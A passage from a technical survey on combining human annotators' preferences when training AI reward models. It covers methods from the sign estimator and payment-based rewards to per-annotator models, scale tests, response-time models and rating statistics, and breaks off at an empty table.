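If each response can have any score, the estimator is a voting method, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most labels. For the five annotators, that ranking is A, B, C, which agrees with 11 of their 15 pairwise preferences, so A comes first. The symmetry assumption, like the conditions in Pivato's theorems, is a reason to expect the vote and the sum to agree.

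Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on their 200 simulated people, using 43,834 pairs of answers. The angle between the estimated vector of feature weights and the true average vector was 63° for the pooled reward and 41° for the sign estimator. The pooled reward ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the true average, and the sign estimator about 8%. If differences between answers were equally likely to point in any direction, an angle of 63° would mean disagreement on 35% of pairs, so most of the error must concern features that rarely decide a comparison.

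The simulated people weren't chosen to satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the improvement is some evidence that the method tolerates departures from it. The method also did better than sorting annotators into two, three or five types and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each, even though that approach uses information about who gave which label. But two simulated people typically differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer an answer. A population with a small minority who have very strong preferences would be a harder test.

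The estimator also has practical drawbacks. Its loss changes in jumps, so Aouad and colleagues train on a smooth approximation that they gradually make steeper. Halving the estimation error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most standard methods.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Developers could also ask annotators directly how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this is necessary even if only one person's preferences matter. They prove that no method can always find the best model from data that record only which response is better for each prompt.

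The proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two possible developers would label the responses identically but care more about different prompts. Any method must therefore give them the same model, which will be wrong for one of them. In a more concrete example, a model that fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, loses by two prompts to one against one that makes small improvements to two other answers, worth 0.2 each.

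This is the problem of the indifferent majority again, with prompts in place of voters. Noisy choices could in principle reveal how intense a preference is, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that they reveal the right kind of intensity. Almost everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both improvements the same large value, even though the second matters more. Their objection applies even to using noise as the unit for one person's utilities, before any comparison between people.

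They asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better of two responses, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The annotators said this took 6–10% longer than just picking one. The reward model then minimises the average of

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

where w is the stated payment for getting y′ instead of y. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so with several annotators the reward difference is their average payment. If payments equalled utilities in the 70/30 example, the fitted reward would be −0.2 and the option would lose. Multiplying one person's payments by ten would multiply her influence by ten, as in any utilitarian sum.

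Whitfill and Slocum compared this training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error in predicting payments on held-out judgments. Part of this gap could come from a difference in units. DPO's implied rewards are in units of noise, and a wrong unit raises squared error even when the order is right, so the comparison is fair only if both sets of predictions are first put on the same scale.

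A second test avoids this problem. Annotators judged responses to three prompts one at a time, then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is good evidence that payments capture how one person weighs one prompt against another, but the test doesn't address whether a dollar is worth as much to one person as to another.

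In a full training run on the payment data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% with DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its payment, the gap widened, with 56.7% for payments and 52.8% for DPO. DPO did better on style, with 66.7% against 55.6% for payments.

### Dividing by each annotator's spread

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation before combining them. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change her preferences between models. The theorem is correct, but it covers only one person, and dividing several people's payments by different numbers changes their relative weights in the average.

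Suppose three annotators would pay +1, +1 and −3 to get A instead of B. The total is −1, so B wins. Variance normalisation divides each annotator's payments by their standard deviation over all the prompts. If the standard deviations are 1, 1 and 3, the payments become +1, +1 and −1, and A wins. Removing the difference in scale is right if the third annotator is richer or writes larger numbers out of habit, but wrong if she has three times as much at stake. The standard deviation also depends on which prompts each annotator saw, so someone who happened to get many medical questions would have a larger one, and each of her judgments would count for less.

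Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that annotators might need different normalisation, and check for this in a histogram of everyone's normalised payments. It has a single peak and thin tails, which they find reassuring. But normalising gives every annotator's payments a standard deviation of 1, so the histogram could look just as smooth even if a dollar were worth ten times as much to one annotator as to another.

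The division is easier to defend on their own interpretation, in which the annotators all estimate how much an improvement matters to the developer. Their scores may then differ the way Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same room do, so correcting for scale makes sense. If the annotators instead represent themselves, or users like them, the division is an ethical choice.

Without the division, money must be the common unit. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is linear in money. Suppose instead that each person's utility is the logarithm of her income plus whatever she gains from a better answer. For an improvement worth 0.0001 units of utility, someone earning $20,000 would pay about $2, and someone earning $200,000 would pay about $20. Adding the payments gives the richer person ten times the weight for the same gain. Dividing by income would fix this example, but only because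 the example assumes that everyone's utility has the same form.

The annotators also only stated payments and never made them, though Whitfill and Slocum note that researchers would ideally collect the money. An annotator can therefore inflate the numbers for the issues she cares about most without paying more, and dividing by her standard deviation only partly limits this.

### A reward model for each annotator

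If developers know who gave each label, they can model each person separately and decide afterwards how to combine the models. But few annotators supply enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch. Halpern and colleagues explain that the usual solution is to describe everybody's rewards with a small number of shared dimensions.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds a complete system this way.

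1. From many annotators' labelled comparisons, learn a few basis functions, each of which scores responses on one dimension. Annotator n's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with her own list of weights wₙ. This is a low-rank reward model.
2. When a user asks a question, have the chatbot draft several responses.
3. Choose a jury of annotators' reward models. Each ranks the drafts, and a voting rule picks the one that the chatbot sends.
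4. As society's values change, recruit new annotators and fit only their weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

Freedman points out that multiplying all of an annotator's weights by a positive number leaves her ranking of the drafts unchanged, so it can't affect the vote. The size of the weights matters only during fitting, where it reflects how consistently she chooses. This makes the system less sensitive to scale than Nash learning on pooled labels. If the majority's utilities in the 70/30 example are halved, each member still picks the majority's option more often than not, so an accurate model of her still votes for it, and the option keeps 70% of the jury.

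The models have to be accurate, though. Suppose each juror's vote simply follows whichever response she picked more often, and members of the majority pick their preferred option 62% of the time. With three comparisons of the pair per person, that option would get only about 48% of the votes and lose. With five, it would get just over 50%. Scale still matters when data are scarce, because people with weak preferences cast more mistaken votes. The protection also covers only linear rescaling. If someone's utilities change nonlinearly, a weighted sum of the same few dimensions may fit them differently and produce another ranking.

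Freedman tested the system on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-picked weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted models ordered 86–91% of pairs of responses correctly. In seven cases out of nine, juries of 30 from a single century usually chose the same response under all four voting rules. Juries drawn from all three centuries did so for only one question out of three. On a question about marriage, the 21st-century jury usually chose one response when the winner was the response with the most first places, and a different one under the Borda count. So even after scale is removed from the problem, the choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places, because chatbots tend to draft near-duplicates and these can't change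 its result.

Developers could average the jurors' scores instead of counting their votes. With a noise scale of 1, the fitted scores in the 70/30 example would be +1 and −3, and the option would lose, as a utilitarian would want. But the scores measure utility divided by noise, so a juror who became twice as consistent would get twice the influence.

They could also normalise the scores first. *DARC* (2026) describes how to do this for scoring models that use different scales, rather than for different people. For each prompt, it converts each model's scores for the candidate responses to z-scores. Applied to annotators, this would be a narrow normalisation, so with two candidates, averaging would amount to a majority vote. A broad normalisation, over all prompts, would give each person more influence on the questions that matter most to her.

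### One example under every proposal

The table applies each proposal to the 70/30 example. The columns show the results with the original utilities, and after the majority's utilities halve or double while everyone's noise scale stays at 1. If the numbers are comparable between people, the mean utilities are −0.2, −0.55 and +0.5, so a utilitarian would reject the option in the first two cases and accept it in the third. The last column shows the results after relabelling one person's numbers, as in the clerk's conversion, which leaves her choices unchanged but alters any payment she states. The table assumes that data are plentiful, that payments equal utilities, and that each person's payments over all prompts have a standard deviation of 2 before any change.

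| Proposal | How it combines people | Original | Majority's halved | Majority's doubled | Can a relabelling matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | One model fitted to all labels | Accept | Reject | Accept | No |
| Nash learning | Vote on pooled labels | Accept | Reject | Accept | No |
| Reweighted loss | Majority of labels for each pair | Accept | Reject | Accept | No |
| Sign estimator | Vote that matches the sum if differences are symmetric | Accept | Reject | Accept | No |
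| Groupwise learning, with the two camps as groups | Separate vote in each group | Each camp gets its choice | Each camp gets its choice | Each camp gets its choice | No |
| Average payment | Sum, with money as the unit | Reject | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| Average payment divided by each person's spread | Normalised sum | Reject | Reject | Reject | No |
| Model per annotator, then a vote | Vote on fitted rankings | Accept | Accept | Accept | No |
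| Model per annotator, then an average | Sum, with noise as the unit | Reject | Reject | Accept | No |

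## Whether annotators' scales can be recovered and compared from their choices

Some of those proposals fit a separate model to each annotator, so developers need to know who gave each label and have enough labels from each person to see how consistently that person chooses. Without these records, they can't tell whether conflicting labels come from disagreement between annotators or from individual annotators choosing inconsistently.

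### One label from each person

Rankings leave out the gaps between a person's options, however many people supply them, and one comparison from each person shows even less.

Suppose each annotator compares responses A and B once, and 60% pick A. As with the 73% choice rate earlier, this could mean that every annotator has a 60% chance of picking A, with a utility difference of 0.405 in noise units, or that 60% of annotators are certain A is better and the other 40% are certain B is. More labels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these populations, because each new label has a 60% chance of favouring A in both. Everyone gains slightly from A in the first population, but in the second the total gain or loss depends on how much each group cares, which the labels can't determine.

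Asking each annotator the same question twice can distinguish a population in which everyone picks A 60% of the time from one in which 60% of people always pick A and the rest never do. Someone who picks A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 52% of annotators would repeat their answer in the first population and all of them would in the second. If half the annotators picked A 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, A would still be chosen 60% of the time overall, and 60% of annotators would repeat their answer. When A is chosen 60% of the time overall, the share who repeat their answer exceeds 52% by twice the variance of p between people.

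The same check would distinguish the 70/30 population from one in which everyone values the option at +0.10, although both have the same pooled choice rate. About 70% of annotators in the first population would repeat their answer, compared with 50% in the second.

Further repeats show more of how p varies between people, but strong preferences remain hard to measure. An annotator who picks A 99% of the time has a utility difference of 4.6 in noise units, and one who picks it 99.9% of the time has a difference of 6.9. In 100 repeats, the first would pick B about once and the second probably never. Aouad and colleagues note that recovering the mix of annotator types is notoriously difficult and often requires panel data, which link each person's choices.

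### Steady annotators and passionate ones

Even unlimited repeats of the same choice reveal only the ratio of an annotator's utility difference to her noise scale, as the clerk's conversion showed. An annotator whose utility for A is 0.75 higher than for B, with a noise scale of 0.5, picks A 82% of the time. A second annotator with a difference of 3 and a noise scale of 2 also picks A 82% of the time, although she has four times as much at stake if their utilities are comparable.

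If the second annotator's utility differences and noise are all four times as large as the first's, the two annotators' choice rates match on every pair, so asking about other pairs doesn't help. The observer can still compare the strengths of one person's preferences. If an annotator's ratio of utility difference to noise is 3 for one pair and 1 for another, and her noise is the same for both, she cares three times as much about the first.

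| Data | What an observer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking per person | Each person's order | The gaps, and the noise |
| One comparison per person | The pooled choice rate for each pair | Whether people differ or waver |
| Repeated comparisons with identities | Each person's utility differences divided by her noise scale | Her utility and noise separately |
| The same, with response times | How cautiously each person decides | A common unit of utility |

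### Response times

If two people choose equally consistently, the one who decides faster may have the clearer preference. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, makes this precise. A person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, a for one option or −a for the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, which increases with the utility difference, while random fluctuations push it both ways. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second, then

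ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2av and (2p − 1)/T = v/a

where p is the chance of picking the better option and T is the average decision time in seconds.

Suppose two annotators both pick A 82% of the time, so their preferences look equally strong from choice frequencies alone, but one takes 2 seconds on average and the other takes 8. Solving the equations gives the fast annotator a drift rate of 0.49 and a threshold of 1.54, and the slow one a drift rate of 0.24 and a threshold of 3.07. Relative to the fluctuations, the fast annotator's preference is twice as strong. The slow annotator is just as consistent because they wait for more evidence.

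Response times still don't provide a common unit, because multiplying a person's drift rate, threshold and fluctuations by the same number changes neither her choices nor her times. The model also describes the time it takes to decide, but annotators spend much of their time reading, so a slow reader would seem to have weak preferences unless the developers measured her reading speed separately. Response times are therefore better evidence about which of an annotator's own preferences are strong than about whether she cares more than somebody else.

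Researchers have also let the size of a person's estimated weights depend on how quickly she answers. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, mention a 2015 paper by Boerger on whether fast responses are more random. They warn that when a model links scale to a personal characteristic in this way, the estimate can also reflect differences in taste associated with that characteristic. For example, if fast annotators mostly care about brevity, a model that emphasises accuracy may wrongly classify them as noisy.

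### The Swait–Louviere test

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test in 1993 for comparing two groups of people when one group's choices may be noisier than the other's. It assumes a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. If X is the difference in features between two responses, a member of group 1 picks the first with probability σ(β·X), where β is a list of K weights. Group 2 has the same tastes but a different scale if its members pick the first response with probability σ(λβ·X), where λ is a single positive number. A λ below 1 brings all of group 2's choice rates closer to one half than group 1's.

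The procedure compares log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities that models give to the recorded choices. A higher value means a better fit.

1. Fit each group separately, with its own K weights, and add the two log-likelihoods to get L_separate.
2. Fit both groups together, with one shared list of weights and a free λ. This gives L_shared.
3. Calculate −2(L_shared − L_separate). If it is too large to be chance, reject shared tastes and stop.
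4. Otherwise, fit both groups again with λ fixed at 1, to get L_equal. If −2(L_equal − L_shared) is too large, reject equal scales.

If the restriction being tested is true and there are enough data, each statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the restriction removes parameters. The separate models have 2K parameters, the shared model has K + 1, and the model with equal scales has K. So the first test has 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom and the second has 1. With G groups, the three models have GK, K + G − 1 and K parameters, so the first test has (G − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom and the second has G − 1.

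If the data cover only one pair of responses, K is 1 and the first test has no degrees of freedom. If one group picks A 80% of the time and another picks it 67% of the time, they could differ in scale or in how good they think A is, and one pair isn't enough to tell which. Testing for shared tastes requires at least two features.

### An example with two groups of annotators

Suppose two groups compare responses that differ either in accuracy or in brevity. Each group judges 500 pairs of each kind.

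| | Picks the more accurate response | Picks the briefer response |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) |
| Group 2 | 335 (67%) | 285 (57%) |

Separate fits give group 1 weights of 1.39 on accuracy and 0.41 on brevity, and group 2 weights of 0.71 and 0.28. A developer who compared these numbers directly might conclude that group 2 cares only half as much about accuracy as group 1. The three fits are as follows.

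| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 4 | −1,245.45 |
| Shared weights, free λ | 3 | −1,245.70 |
| Shared weights, λ = 1 | 2 | −1,256.85 |

The first statistic is 0.5, below the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, so the data are compatible with shared tastes. The second statistic is 22.3, so the developer rejects equal scales. The estimate of λ is 0.53.

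*Taste or Scale?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in choices between cancer treatments by simulated patients and caregivers. The test found a difference in scale (p < 0.05) but no clear difference in tastes (p > 0.10). The simulation illustrates the method but doesn't show how real patients and caregivers differ.

A λ of 0.53 could mean that group 2 is almost twice as noisy as group 1, or that it is equally noisy but its members care roughly half as much about both features. Users of the test usually assume the first, but both explanations predict the same choice rates. "Equal scales" therefore means only that the ratio of utility to noise is the same in both groups.

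A difference in scale is easier to attribute to noise when it appears in the same people under different conditions. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* compares the first, second and final batches of questions in a survey, and treats a fall in scale towards the end as a sign of fatigue. People are unlikely to care half as much about their health by the end of a questionnaire, so noise is the more plausible explanation. Developers could make the same comparison using labels from the beginning and end of an annotator's shift.

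They could also test whether a new annotation screen changes what people choose or only how consistently they choose. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on travel choices in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* Some questions displayed names such as "car" and "bus" as column headings, and others listed them alongside time and cost. After allowing for differences in scale, they found that the placement of the names had no statistically significant effect on the weights.

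### When tastes differ

The second test can mislead if the first is skipped. Suppose group 2 has the opposite priorities to group 1, picking the more accurate response 60% of the time and the briefer one 80% of the time. The best shared model then predicts 70% for every choice rate, with λ equal to 1. The first statistic is 96.6, which rejects shared tastes. But the second is zero, so a developer who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that the groups have the same tastes and the same scale.

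The same problem arises in real surveys. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports a survey in South Africa and Zimbabwe in which the test rejected the hypothesis that preferences were the same across locations (χ² = 44.47, p < 0.01). The researchers therefore couldn't test for a difference in scale and modelled the choices from each location separately.

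This limits the test's use in combining preferences. If two groups have the same tastes and differ only in scale, they rank every pair of responses in the same order. Adding their utilities gives that order too, whatever weight each group gets. Rescaling one group can change the choice between two responses only if the groups disagree about them, and then the model with shared tastes doesn't fit. So the test can measure the relative scale of two groups only when they have no disagreement for that scale to settle. Their relative scale may still affect how much the two groups count against a third that disagrees with both.

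Assuming that one feature matters equally to everyone would provide a common unit, but the result can depend on which feature is chosen. Suppose the two groups with opposite priorities are equally large and have to choose between a more accurate response and a briefer one.

| Assumption | Group 1's preference for the accurate response | Group 2's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is equal | +0.98 | −0.98 | 0 |
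| Accuracy matters equally | +0.98 | −3.35 | −2.37 |
| Brevity matters equally | +0.98 | −0.29 | +0.69 |

The accurate response wins if brevity is the common unit, and the brief response wins if accuracy is the common unit. All three rows fit the choice data equally well, so choosing one requires a judgment about what matters equally to people. Treating money as a common unit requires the same kind of judgment.

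### Random differences in scale

The Swait–Louviere test compares groups that the analyst defines in advance. Some economists have tried to estimate how much scale varies between individuals. They use mixed logit models, in which each person has her own weights and the analyst estimates how these weights are distributed in the population. Their models multiply all of a person's weights by a random number α, which is supposed to represent her scale.

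Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), argue that differences in people's scales, α, can't be separated from differences in their tastes, β. A person's choices depend on α only through the products αβ. If α varies, people with large weights on one feature tend to have large weights on the others, but such a correlation can also arise for other reasons. Hess and Train give the example of anglers who care more than average about both the number of fish at a site and its scenery. These anglers may simply care about quality, and their choices may be just as noisy as other people's.

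Hess and Rose illustrate the problem with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each between two routes that differed in time and cost. They fitted four models in which the weights were lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms followed a normal distribution.

| How the weights vary between people | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | −9,462.84 |
| Independently, then multiplied by a random α | 5 | −9,326.45 |
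| With correlation, but no α | 5 | −9,326.70 |
| With correlation and a random α | 6 | −9,323.86 |

Adding α to the first model improves the log-likelihood by 136, but allowing the weights to be correlated, without any α, improves it by the same amount, so the improvement is not strong evidence that scale varies. The second and third models are equivalent here because multiplying lognormal variables gives another lognormal variable. They differ only because of errors in the simulations that Hess and Rose used to fit them. Once the model includes correlation, the estimated variation in α is indistinguishable from zero.

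The result was different when the weights followed normal distributions. Adding a random α then improved the log-likelihood by about 307, even though the weights were already correlated. The improvement may only reflect a better-fitting distribution, because multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one changes its shape and gives it longer tails. It therefore doesn't prove that α captures something new. The analyst can't tell in either case how much of the variation comes from scale.

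Hess and Rose say that their objection doesn't apply to models that link scale to observed characteristics, such as the groups in the Swait–Louviere test, but they still advise care. Disagreement within a group can look like noise. In the first example with two groups, suppose that 78% of group 2 have the same preferences as group 1, the other 22% have the opposite preferences, and everyone is equally consistent. Group 2 would then pick the more accurate response 67% of the time and the briefer one 56% of the time, very close to the rates in the example. The test would again give group 2 a smaller scale, although nobody in it is noisier than anyone in group 1.

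Asking annotators the same questions twice would reveal the difference. If everyone in group 2 picked the more accurate response 67% of the time, they would give the same answer twice to 56% of the accuracy questions, compared with 68% if the group consisted of two consistent camps.

Hess and Train describe a weak conclusion that an analyst can still draw from a model with random scales. The analyst compares an unrestricted model with one in which all correlation between weights comes from α, keeping each weight's distribution the same in both. If the data don't reject the restriction, the correlations have the form that differences in scale alone would produce. But other causes could produce the same form, or the dataset could be too small to reveal them. The restriction also isn't safe to assume in advance. Hess and Train cite a study by Michael Keane and Nada Wasi in which the best-fitting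 restriction varied across ten datasets.

### What to collect from annotators

The most useful additions to reward data are a persistent identifier for each annotator and some repeated questions. Developers could ask annotators to judge a sample of pairs again on another day, with the order of the responses reversed so that a habit of picking the first one isn't mistaken for consistency. The delay also makes annotators less likely to simply repeat their earlier answers from memory.

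All annotators should also judge some of the same pairs. Jordan Louviere and colleagues warned in 2008 that completely individualising a choice experiment mixes up the effects of the questions with differences between people. The same could happen when each annotator gets different prompts. If one annotator mostly sees medical questions with an obvious best answer, and another mostly compares poems, the first may look more consistent even if both have the same noise scale.

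Reward data are usually much too sparse for this kind of analysis, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot arena, where people made more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 language models, so each model took part in over 26,000. A reward model can still predict choices by learning from the features of similar responses, but one label for a pair of responses doesn't show how consistently anybody would choose between them.

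Comparing individuals takes many labels from each. Suppose two annotators' utility differences are 1.5 and 0.75 times their respective noise scales, so that they pick the better response 82% and 68% of the time. The variance of an estimated log-odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)) after n repeats, which is 6.7/n for the first annotator and 4.6/n for the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, a developer needs about 160 repeats from each. With 20 repeats, the expected difference is only about one standard error. Very consistent annotators are also hard to measure, because someone who picks A 95% of the time has a 36% chance of picking it in all 20 repeats, which makes the best-fitting utility difference infinite.

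The full Swait–Louviere test needs even more data. With 50 annotators and 5 features, the separate models have 250 weights and the shared model has 54 parameters, so the first test has 196 degrees of freedom. If each annotator supplied 20 labels, the separate models would have only four labels per weight, and the chi-squared approximation would be unreliable.

Combining annotators into a few groups, for example by language or training, makes the test practical. In the two-group example, 1,000 labels from each group were easily enough to detect a halving of scale. But that calculation assumes the labels are independent. If all the labels in a group came from five people, one person's unusual tastes could look like a feature of the whole group, so the developer would have to account for variation between its members.

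A method that needs far fewer labels starts from the pooled reward r and estimates only one number for each annotator, αₙ, assuming that she picks x over y with probability σ(αₙ(r(x) − r(y))). But it also assumes that everyone shares the tastes behind the pooled reward. Suppose the pooled reward depends only on accuracy, and one annotator always picks the briefer response. If accuracy and brevity are unrelated in the data, she will pick the response with the higher reward half the time, and her estimated αₙ will be zero. A developer who used αₙ to find and remove the noisiest annotators would remove her first, even though she would give the same answers if asked again.

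## Statistical tests for results based on ratings

Many developers ask annotators to rate responses, say from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between them. Ratings seem to show how strong a preference is without repeated choices, but annotators use rating scales differently. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) imagine two people rating texts from 0 to 100, one using only scores between 0 and 10 and the other only scores between 90 and 100. An analyst can test whether a result depends on habits like these, but must first decide which differences in scale to allow for.

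### One recoding or many

The null hypothesis could be that a result stays the same under any increasing recoding of the ratings, provided the same recoding is applied to everyone. This suits cases where annotators agree on what the labels mean but nobody knows how far apart the labels are. Researchers usually assume that the gaps are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of 38 papers on generated text, in which 31 treated the gaps as equal and only one gave a reason.

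Alternatively, the null hypothesis could be that multiplying each annotator's ratings by a separate positive factor does not change the result. This is appropriate when annotators spread their ratings differently, so that one person's gap of two points may mean as much as another's gap of four.

A result can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose three annotators rate responses A and B.

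| Annotator | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | +4 |

A has the higher mean, 3.33 against 2.67. No common recoding can give B the higher mean, because A's ratings from highest to lowest are 5, 3, 2 and B's are 4, 3, 1, so A's is at least as high in each position. But if the third annotator's ratings are divided by 3, the differences (A minus B) total −0.67, and B has the higher mean.

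### Three tests of the same differences

Each annotator may scale her ratings by a different factor, so the analyst starts with the difference between her ratings of the two options. Any constant added to all her ratings cancels, and a positive factor changes the size of the difference but not its sign. Three common tests use these differences in different ways.

- The sign test counts how many differences are positive, and asks how often a fair coin would give a count at least as lopsided.
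- The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives t = √n × mean / standard deviation for n annotators.
- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. It then puts the signs back and adds up the ranks.

Suppose ten annotators rate A and B from 0 to 100. Nine prefer A, by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10 points, and the tenth prefers B by 1 point. The table shows the effect of stretching only the tenth annotator's scale.

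| Tenth annotator's difference | Total | Sign test | Signed-rank test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +53 | p = 0.021 | p = 0.004 | p = 0.0008 |
| −20 | +34 | p = 0.021 | p = 0.084 | p = 0.24 |
| −60 | −6 | p = 0.021 | p = 0.084 | p = 0.93 |

The sign test gives the same result in every row. The t-test result changes because one large difference moves the mean and inflates the standard deviation. If everyone's ratings were multiplied by the same factor, the mean and standard deviation would also be multiplied by that factor and t would stay the same, so the t-test has the same invariances as the utilitarian sum. The signed-rank result changes as the tenth annotator's difference goes from the smallest to the largest, then stays the same because no rank is higher than 10.

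The result of the signed-rank test can also change when everyone's ratings are recoded in the same way, even if the recoding preserves their order. Suppose one annotator rates two responses 5 and 4, and another rates them 1 and 3. The second annotator's difference is larger, but recoding 5 as 10 makes the first annotator's difference larger. RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, describes a remedy by the psychologist Diana Kornbrot, which is to rank all the ratings together before subtracting. An order-preserving recoding applied to everyone's ratings then has no effect, but multiplying each annotator's ratings by a different factor can still change the ranks.

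In *Minimax Optimality of Sign Test for Paired Heterogeneous Data*, Zhang, Razaviyayn and Tse (2018) model pairs of measurements that each have their own unknown scale. The scale multiplies both the average difference and the noise, as the clerk's conversion did. They look for the test most likely to detect a difference under the least favourable set of scales. If the direction of the difference is known in advance, no test beats the sign test by this standard, even though the measurements follow normal distributions. Shifting and stretching the data doesn't affect a test's worst case, which suggests that only the signs are informative.

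This protection reduces statistical power when the scales are equal. For independent, normally distributed differences with the same mean and variance, the sign test's efficiency relative to the t-test is 2/π, so in large samples it needs about 157 annotators to match a t-test with 100. The signed-rank test needs about 105.

### When the tests disagree

The sign test compares how many people prefer each option, while the t-test compares the mean difference in ratings with zero. Both can be right and still favour different options. In a sample of 1,000 people from the 70/30 population, 700 would value an option at +1 and 300 at −3. The sign test would favour the option and the t-test its alternative, each with p below 0.001. The choice between the options therefore depends on whether the sizes of the differences are comparable between people. The disagreement doesn't prove that anyone's scale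 is arbitrary, since the numbers might still be comparable.

A milder disagreement, in which only one test finds a significant result, may be due only to the sign test's lower power. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) compares two methods for getting language models to answer questions in many languages. It uses a sign test to check how often one method wins across languages and a signed-rank test to check whether its gains are larger. The method that supplied more context did significantly better on both tests in 6 of 10 datasets for Mistral-7B, but in only 3 for GPT-4o-mini.

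Agreement between the tests doesn't prove that a result is invariant to rescaling either. All three favoured A in the first row of the ten-annotator example, but stretching one person's scale changed which option had the higher total.

### How different the scales would have to be

Some set of factors can reverse almost any total, so a more useful question is how large the factors must be. Let P be the total of the positive differences and N the total size of the negative ones, with P larger than N. Suppose each person's factor can lie anywhere between 1/k and k.

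1. The worst case for A shrinks every difference in its favour by 1/k and stretches every difference against it by k.
2. The total is then P/k − kN.
3. This is negative when k² is greater than P/N.

The reversal threshold is therefore √(P/N). For the three voters with differences of +1, +1 and −1.5, P is 2 and N is 1.5, so the threshold is about 1.15. At that threshold, the differences are about +0.87, +0.87 and −1.73, and the result is a tie. In the first row of the ten-annotator example, P is 54 and N is 1, so the threshold is about 7.3.

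Financial economists use the same arithmetic. Bernardo and Ledoit (2000) show in *Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing* that limiting the ratio of an investment's expected gains to its expected losses is equivalent to limiting the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight on future outcomes. In the voting case, the largest factor is k² times the smallest, and k² has to reach P/N.

The threshold describes a worst case, in which every supporter of A exaggerates and every supporter of B understates. A large group's total is much more reliable if people's factors are unrelated to their preferences. A low threshold is therefore a reason to check whether the two sides use the scale differently, which the Swait–Louviere test can sometimes help determine. With more than two options, the analyst can calculate the threshold for the winner against each rival and report the smallest.

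### An interval for the threshold

The threshold also depends on which annotators happened to take part. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing new samples from the original one.

1. Draw annotators at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Keep all of an annotator's ratings together.
2. Calculate L = ½ ln(P/N) for the new sample.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values gives an interval for L.
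4. If the whole interval is above zero, take the exponential of each end to get an interval for the threshold.

L is negative in samples where B has the higher total. Without the sign, every sample would give a threshold of at least 1, and the interval would not show that B might be ahead. If the interval for L includes zero, the data don't show which option has the higher total, even on the original scale.

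Suppose 120 annotators prefer A by one point, 60 prefer B by one point and 20 rate them equally. The threshold is √2, about 1.41, with an interval from about 1.21 to 1.65. A developer who thinks that factors range only from 1/1.1 to 1.1 can be fairly confident in A, but not one who thinks they could reach 1.5. The interval treats the prompts as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the result might change with different prompts.

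Keeping each annotator's ratings together matters because they aren't independent. Similarly, *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, resamples whole programming problems because solutions to the same problem in different programming languages are correlated. One of its two competitions has only 10 problems, so the tests there have little statistical power.

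Three voters are far too few. Of the 27 equally likely samples, 8 leave out the third voter, which makes the threshold infinite, and 7 others give B the higher total.

### When a common recoding can change the means

If all annotators read the labels alike, the analyst can drop the separate factors and consider recodings that apply to everyone. Suppose 40% of annotators give A a rating of 1, 60% give it a 5, and everyone gives B a 3. A's mean is 3.4 and B's is 3. If the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are recoded as 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4, A's mean falls to 2.8, B's stays at 3, and B wins. Under either coding, 60% of annotators rate A higher.

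To see why, start everybody at the lowest code and add the gap to the next label for each person whose rating reaches it. If gⱼ is the gap just below label j, then

mean of A − mean of B = Σ gⱼ × [P(A ≥ j) − P(B ≥ j)]

where P(A ≥ j) is the share of annotators who rate A at j or higher.

| Rating of at least | Share for A | Share for B | Difference | Original gap | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
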